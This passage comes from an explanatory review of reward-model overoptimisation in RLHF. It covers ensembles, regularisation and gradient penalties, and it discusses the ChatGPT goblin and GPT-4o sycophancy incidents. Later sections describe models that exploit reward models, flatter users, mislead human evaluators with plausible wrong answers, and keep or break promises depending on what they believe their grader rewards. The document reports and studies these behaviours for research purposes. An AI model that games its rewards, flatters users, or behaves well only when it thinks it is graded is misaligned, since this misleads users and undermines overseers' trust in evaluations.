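| Five scores | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 5.0 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | −0.61 |

B still has the higher mean because averaging only dilutes the error. The minimum is safe from this error as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate the response, but it is too low whenever any model underrates the response. The variance penalty lowers the score wherever the models disagree, including on good responses that are unlike their training data.

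Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models of the same size, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three ways of combining an ensemble's rewards (the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty) beat the average single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the rest with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which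 significantly lowered the final gold score. Ensembles still helped when the researchers used larger reward models or more data.

### When the reward models share an error

An error shared by every reward model in an ensemble distorts the optimal policy far more than the same error in one model. In the earlier example at β = 0.1, if only one of five reward models overrates the response by 1, the mean reward is 0.2 too high, and the formula for the optimum gives the response a probability of 0.07%. If all five overrate it by 1, the probability still reaches 69%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors average out to zero across reward models, training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward, but an error common to all the models persists.

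To test how much reward models differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the same language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on human comparisons. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out summaries, the largest ones had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when picking the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Their disagreement grew during PPO, as the policy moved away from the labelled data.

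Reward models that shared a pretraining run were more alike, and they tended to overrate the outputs that the others chose. Ensembles of five separately pretrained models therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. However, pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and even separately pretrained models had some errors in common. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

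Coste and colleagues got their more optimistic results with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. This may be because the labels came from a gold reward model and the label noise was random. Random noise affects each reward model a little differently, so an ensemble can detect it. If human labellers consistently favour long answers, every reward model learns the same preference and the ensemble members don't disagree.

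The two studies' results also conflict on the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse than the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation.

Running several reward models also takes more memory and computing. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a way to estimate uncertainty for a single trained reward model that needs less of both. Another option is to average the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models into one network, which takes no more memory or computing to run than any of the originals. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, work that followed theirs tried this only with reward models from the same pretraining run. Averaging is unlikely to work for separately pretrained networks, because the same parameter can have a different role in each. An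 averaged network also gives only one score, so it can't show whether the original models disagree. Wolf and colleagues trained over repeated rounds and found that parameter averaging made little difference with small reward models.

### Keeping the scores near zero

Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which can stop an ensemble from working as intended. If one reward model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum comes from that model and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to (r(w) + r(l))², for each pair with winner w and loser l. The penalty pulls the two scores towards opposite sides of zero without affecting their difference.

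Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use a similar penalty to make a single reward model more reliable. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR) applies to a whole batch of B comparisons at once:

$$L=L_{\text{comparisons}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[r(w_i)+r(l_i)\big]\right)^2$$

They argue that a reward model becomes overconfident much as an ordinary classifier does. Its score is the product of the scoring layer's weights and the response's hidden state. The weights hardly grew during training, so the reward model widened the gaps between scores mainly by making some hidden states much longer than others. The spread in lengths was different on unfamiliar prompts and responses, which can produce extreme scores. With BSR, the lengths varied less and stayed in a similar range on new data.

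It isn't clear why the penalty has this effect. Hong and colleagues say that it targets individual scores with a large magnitude, but the formula penalises only the batch average, so scores of +100 and −100 cancel out and incur no penalty.

In the first experiments, the reward models learned from 51,200 comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. With the usual loss, their rank correlation with ArmoRM (Kendall's tau) was 0.71 on new prompts and 0.59 when the responses also came from unfamiliar language models. Reward models trained with BSR agreed with ArmoRM most closely in all four combinations of familiar and new prompts and responses. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO. Its ArmoRM score levelled off halfway through training with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the BSR one.

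The gains were less clear with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on a better dataset. The table gives its accuracy on RM-Bench, where the hard pairs differ only subtly:

| BSR weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

BSR thus improved accuracy on hard pairs but reduced it on easy ones. This may be worthwhile, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the trained policy's quality. With λ = 0.001, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.02%, compared with 8.41% for the ordinary reward model. The paper calls this a 7% gain, but that is a relative figure for a difference of only 0.6 percentage points. Responses were also 39% shorter, which is stronger evidence that BSR reduced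 the incentive to write long answers.

*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tested a similar penalty with weights of up to 0.1, found no reason to adopt it, and left it out of the default setup.

### Giving paraphrases the same score

A reward model should give nearly the same score to two responses that mean the same thing. *reWordBench* (2025) describes adding a term to the training loss that penalizes the reward model for scoring a training example and its paraphrase differently. Another language model writes the paraphrases. This reduces how much a policy can raise its reward by changing only the wording of a response.

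Training on paraphrases also made the reward model more robust to quite different changes to the text, and a stronger penalty increased the benefit. When the researchers used the reward model to improve a language model's outputs, a judge model consistently preferred the results to those obtained with an ordinary reward model. However, the penalty can't correct an error that depends on meaning. If a reward model overrates flattery, it can give the same excessive score to every paraphrase of a compliment.

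### Steering the policy towards flat regions

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies a related idea to the policy instead of the reward model. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a narrow peak in the learned reward is probably an error. Training should therefore avoid policies whose reward would change sharply after a small change in their parameters. The method maximises

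$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where J is the average proxy reward, θ stands for the policy's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty's gradient exactly would be expensive, so each update approximates it:

1. Sample responses and compute the ordinary policy gradient.
2. Move the parameters a tiny distance along this gradient and compute the gradient again on the same responses.
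3. Use the difference between the two gradients to adjust the update, so that the policy moves towards places where the gradient is smaller.

In the paper's maths experiments, this lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds anyway.

In the paper's theory, a small gradient favours flat maxima, a flat maximum makes it unlikely that two similar responses have very different scores, and fewer such pairs mean fewer reward errors. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, as in robot control, but text consists of separate tokens and has no obvious measure of distance between responses.

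The researchers therefore tested the link by measuring the gradient in the long Pythia runs, where they periodically reset the reference policy to the latest policy. After each reset, the gradient jumped and then shrank, and as it shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell too. The resets raised the policy's win rate, judged by the gold model, from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, several resets lead to the same optimum as a single run with a weaker KL penalty. But a weaker penalty did less well, so the benefit must have come from the path the policy took.

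The next table compares the methods on general instructions, with each method's strength tuned separately. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the comparisons and judged the win rates.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
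| Gradient penalty, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty helped most when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate of three reward models, resets did slightly better.

The contrast was greater on school maths problems when a small language model was the judge. Without a penalty, the policy learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient grew as it started doing so. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached a final accuracy of 1.9% with no penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

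Flatness indicates accuracy only if the reward model's errors create narrow peaks in the reward. A steady bias towards long answers creates no such peak, because each added sentence raises the score only a little. The researchers warn that a gradient penalty could even encourage reward hacking if the reward model has a broad, flat region of overrated responses, although they didn't see this happen. A small gradient can also mean that the policy's responses all score about the same, which Razin and colleagues showed makes learning slow.

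### Starting from a more conservative policy

Developers sometimes train a policy on existing comparisons first, for example with DPO, and then continue with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. A higher β in DPO keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so one might expect it to exploit the reward model less during reinforcement learning.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (June 2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version on school maths problems against the average score of three small reward models. As a measure of reward hacking, they used the amount by which growth in the proxy reward exceeded growth in accuracy, added up over the run:

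| β in DPO | Reward hacking | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The paper reports a perfect rank correlation of 1.0 between β and reward hacking, but across only three conditions. Three values in random order would be strictly increasing one time in six. The paper gives no error bars, so the differences could also be variation between runs.

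The proposed explanation is that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied and concentrates them where the reward models disagree, so reinforcement learning quickly finds responses that some of the reward models overrate. The higher disagreement in the table fits this explanation, but there is little support for the claim that a high β makes responses less varied. The policies' entropy, a measure of how varied their choices are, was almost identical after DPO, at 0.81 to 0.82. The derivation in the paper's appendix contradicts the claim, because it shows entropy rising with β.

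The measure of hacking is also hard to compare between runs. It divides each reward by its starting value, so it can become enormous when that value is close to zero. In the run with the lowest β, the difference between the two rewards at one point reached about minus three million, which the total leaves out because it counts only positive differences. Finally, β also set the strength of the KL penalty during the later reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of conservative DPO from that of the later penalty.

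## Finding reward errors in the behaviour of trained systems

Some reward errors get past the checks before training and the limits on the policy during training. Developers learn of them only when people use the finished model and notice a behaviour, such as an odd word or too much praise. The developers then have to work out which of many training signals favoured it.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

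The most detailed public account of such a search concerns the word "goblin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1, newly launched in ChatGPT, was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking its answers for verbal tics. One safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to count those too. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. A few months later GPT-5.4 used the words even more often, and OpenAI started a second investigation.

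The first clue was that mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its average response contained about 78 times as many as the average response without that personality. If the word had simply become fashionable online, its use should have spread more evenly. Nerdy's written instructions were to use playful language, which explained some of the whimsy but not why it grew from one model to the next, so the staff suspected the training.

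Researchers collected outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs containing these words. Comparing outputs for the same task matters because fantasy stories, for example, might contain more goblins and also earn higher scores for unrelated reasons. The percentage counts datasets and doesn't measure the size of the bonus, but even a small bonus can matter if the answers to a task are otherwise about equally good.

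This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not those in other responses, because OpenAI applied the reward only together with the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training with and without the instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This fits the earlier point that, because parameters are shared, an update favouring one response also favours similar responses elsewhere.

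The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning. Developers sometimes use a model's own responses as fine-tuning examples, so a tic that reinforcement learning has rewarded can end up in the next set of demonstrations. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

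OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of the creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention these creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

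The audit is good evidence that this reward favoured the words. It is less clear how much of their spread came from shared parameters and how much from reused outputs, since GPT-5.5 was exposed to both. The direct test would be to repeat a training run with only the reward removed, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

An earlier error was more serious. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

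OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

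A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, the honest reply's combined score is higher by 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.1. At 50%, the flattering reply's combined score is higher by 0.1, so raising the weight by 20 percentage points reverses which reply training favours.

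The thumbs signal was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

The checks before release missed the problem for different reasons. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but this trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The new reward used the same kind of data, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing an error in it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

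By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's written instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

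These measures target known kinds of misbehaviour. They did not stop the goblins, which nobody had thought to test for and which seemed harmless in any single answer.

### How large the biases are

Neither case shows how strongly a bias in a reward model carries over to the policy. In controlled experiments, researchers can measure the reward model's bias with edited pairs like those described earlier, and separately measure how common the feature is in the policy's outputs before and after training.

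**Length** is the bias with the longest record. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets:

| | WebGPT (general questions) | Stack Exchange (technical questions) | RLCD (dialogue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
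| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The researchers sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each group, to find the share of the increase that was not due to length. On WebGPT, nearly all the increase came from writing longer answers. The Stack Exchange policy had less room to lengthen its answers because they were already close to the length limit.

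For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. A simulated judge rated these policies about as highly as those trained on the learned reward. The judge may have favoured long answers, but this can't explain the whole result, because on WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than the length reward did but won only 48% of comparisons.

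The preference labels in all three datasets favoured longer responses only slightly. The reward models turned this imbalance into a strong correlation between length and reward, which the policies then exploited.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct one and a wordy correct one. The oldest model gave wordy answers higher scores. Several recent models, trained on data selected to remove that bias, gave them lower scores and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

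**Formatting** can produce an even stronger preference. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removed only the formatting from responses with bold text or lists, then had various models choose between the two versions. An unbiased model would choose each about half the time. The reward model FsfairX chose the formatted version in 95.5% of the pairs for bold text and 68.5% of those for lists. ArmoRM, which supplied the "true" reward in several of the experiments above, chose bold text in 98% of pairs but had almost no preference about lists.

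Very little data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with a list from a set of about 71,600 comparisons, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 comparisons that favoured lists (0.7% of the data) raised this to 77.5%. Adding the same share of comparisons that favoured bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

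Policies trained on the biased reward models used the favoured formatting more often. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO amplified the bias more than a single round of DPO. One round of the repeated version with 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as the single round with 60,000. In each new round, the reward model labels the latest policy's responses, so it can reward formatting that the policy has only just begun to use.

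A reward model's strong preference for a feature isn't always an error, because people may share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, and people and reward models judged the same pairs of answers. The tested models, which included language models used as judges, preferred structured answers such as lists 89.5% of the time and padded ones 60.1%. But people liked structure too, so the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 15% of the pairs testing structure. For jargon and for vague answers, they disagreed on more than half.

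Flattery starts with labellers' comparisons between a response that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when these comparisons lead a reward model to reward agreement. If the model fits the preferences exactly, the average of its score for agreeing minus its score for correcting equals the average log odds that labellers prefer agreement.

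The reward can therefore favour correction on average even when labellers choose agreement more often. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where agreement would be dangerous. They choose agreement in 54% of cases overall. The log odds of choosing agreement are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth. The strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine, so the average is −0.09 and the reward slightly favours correction.

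Now suppose a policy agrees with a false belief with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing responses and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. At the optimum under a KL penalty, the probability of agreeing changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

If p is 20%, all agreeing responses score 0.5 higher than all correcting ones, and β = 0.5, agreement rises to 40%. If p is only 1%, it rises to 2.7%. The same reward error therefore has much less effect on a policy that rarely accepts the false belief to begin with.

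To measure the gap in real reward models, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and had a language model produce 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling to a different set of responses. On the prompts where agreement had scored higher, the selected answers became more sycophantic as n increased, and on the others they became less so. A policy trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct, so the 30% to 40% figure may not hold for responses it writes without those instructions.

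A related bias favours **confidence**. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer stated flatly higher than the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

These biases are hard to study one at a time because they interact. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. This is likely because expressions of doubt lengthen answers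 and reward models already give them lower scores.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the run a success. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for removing biases and found that none was published with enough information about the trained policy to rule out such a substitution. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in the reward model FsfairX. Extra training to remove several biases lowered its preference for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

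### Wrong answers that convince people

Human judges can't find a reward error that also fools them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces such errors. They used two tasks whose correct answers they knew and asked people to check a model's work before and after PPO.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, all experienced in reading and question-answering, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. One version of the training used a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another used a general reward model built from data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

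In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This reward imitated what evaluators did in a pilot study, and it matched their verdicts better than true correctness did.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
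|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. After they were trained with the task-specific reward, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong, which is worse than chance. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

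Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often incoherent, and it sometimes switched sides partway through. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which many wrong programs passed.

Training on the true reward instead improved correctness, and the resulting models misled people far less often when they were wrong. This control indicates that the reward error was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is the weakest of the three because it rests on ten evaluators, is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and involves a hand-written reward.

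Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the PPO-trained model's internal activations. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one was almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises unintentionally in training.

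The 2026 results on confidence suggest the same for newer models, since the policy became less accurate while stating its answers more confidently. But Lamparth and colleagues scored those answers automatically and did not measure whether the answers misled anyone. The effect on human evaluators could be larger or smaller with today's much stronger models, or when evaluators have more time.

### Tracing a behaviour to its reward

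OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without "goblin" is the simplest way to trace a behaviour, but someone first has to suspect the feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for such features. In one test, it generated possible explanations for the scores a public reward model gave to 50 pairs of responses, then filtered the explanations using edited versions of the responses. Six possible biases remained, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language. Further training based on these findings made the reward model more resistant to superficial features on two bias benchmarks, which suggests that at least some of the explanations were right.

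Both approaches require access to the reward model. An outside auditor may have only the model before and after reinforcement learning. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this pair to reconstruct the reward, in three steps:

1. For each prompt, they collect one response from the trained model and four from the original. A new network learns to give the trained model's response the highest score. It succeeds by learning what training made more common, which is the reward implied by the change in behaviour.
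2. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits each score into contributions from a small number of features, such as restating the question. Another language model names a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest.
3. The researchers compare each feature's contribution in known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution. They flag a feature if it raises the reward in those examples and its contribution is more than two standard deviations above normal.

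Suppose restating the question usually adds 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 in the hacked examples. That is three standard deviations above its usual value, so the method flags it. A feature for answering the question correctly might add 2.0 in every example, and the method would not flag it despite its larger contribution.

The researchers tested the reconstruction on models they had trained with five known reward models. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals. A new policy trained on the recovered reward won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original trained policy, so the two were hard to tell apart. On a set of responses with a length bias, the flagged features ranked a hacked response above a normal one 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule specific to that bias.

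The third step needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so the method can't flag a problem that nobody has recognised, although an auditor could still read through the list of features. The recovered reward also describes every difference between the two models, whatever caused it. For a model with the goblin habit, it would probably show a preference for goblins. Finding out whether that preference came from a reward or from reused fine-tuning data requires the developer's training records.

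### Rewarded habits and reward-seeking

Two models can produce the same rewarded behaviour for different reasons. One may have a habit that earned reward in training, while the other acts on information about its grader's criteria. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case reward-seeking. The grader can be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitoring system. A model that always skips difficult software tests may be following a narrow habit without representing the grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to earn reward.

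A reward-seeking model should change its behaviour when what it treats as true about its grader changes, while a habit should stay the same. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, built a test on this difference. Models may not treat a claim about the grader as true when it appears in their prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned them on invented articles and textbooks that presented the claim as fact.

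One such claim is not enough. If the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style, the model may switch to that style because it infers that users like it too. The researchers therefore set the grader against somebody else, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. They trained two copies of each model on opposite claims and computed

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f,\text{ other wants not-}f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants not-}f,\text{ other wants } f)$$

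where f is a feature of the output, such as one of two equivalent ways to write a loop in Python. If the first copy uses the feature 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points and the model mostly follows the grader. With the percentages reversed, the gap is −50 and it mostly follows the other party. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap near zero.

The researchers applied the test to several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between other parties stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what the documents said the grader rewarded. In one scenario, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. Whether it kept the promise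 varied with what the documents said the grader rewarded.

To validate the measure, the researchers tried it on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one to defer to the user, one to the grader and one to OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy deferred to. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to exploit their rewards. One model's average gap rose from 33 to 86 points after that training. The other's changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression of how strongly it had learned to cheat.

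By this standard, the mentions of goblins look like a habit. They became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, where the Nerdy reward did not apply. A model that adjusted its behaviour to the grader would have had no reason to mention goblins there, unless it had misjudged which answers earned the reward. Longer answers, extra lists and GPT-4o's flattery are also consistent with habit, although nobody appears to have tested those models for reward-seeking.

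Wen and colleagues' programming result is harder to classify. The trained model's wrong programs passed tests that evaluators wrote later, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model may have learned to predict such tests. But a habit of writing programs that work on easy cases would produce the same result, because training rewarded programs that pass simple tests and people with ten minutes tend to write simple tests.

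The evidence for reward-seeking comes mainly from the o3 checkpoints. The documents in the published example described automatic graders for programming, and the models were not finished products. The results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader. They don't show that a learned reward model has this effect, or how much of the effect remains after safety training. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though awareness alone doesn't show that the grader changed what the model did.

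A habit might still develop into broader reward-seeking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploiting surface features, such as length and flattery, from exploiting the evaluator itself, and suggests that training on simple shortcuts can lead to the second. The Redwood models partly support this, since training one of them to cheat greatly increased its grader gap. But that training deliberately targeted reward hacking, and it had much less effect on the other model. Neither result shows that a mild stylistic bias would lead to reward-seeking.

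The repair depends on whether the model has learned a habit or is seeking reward. A developer can treat a habit by removing the reward behind it and cleaning the data that spreads it, as OpenAI did with the goblins. With a reward-seeking model, training against one bad behaviour may change only what the model expects graders to reward. It could then behave well in every test it recognises and differently elsewhere.
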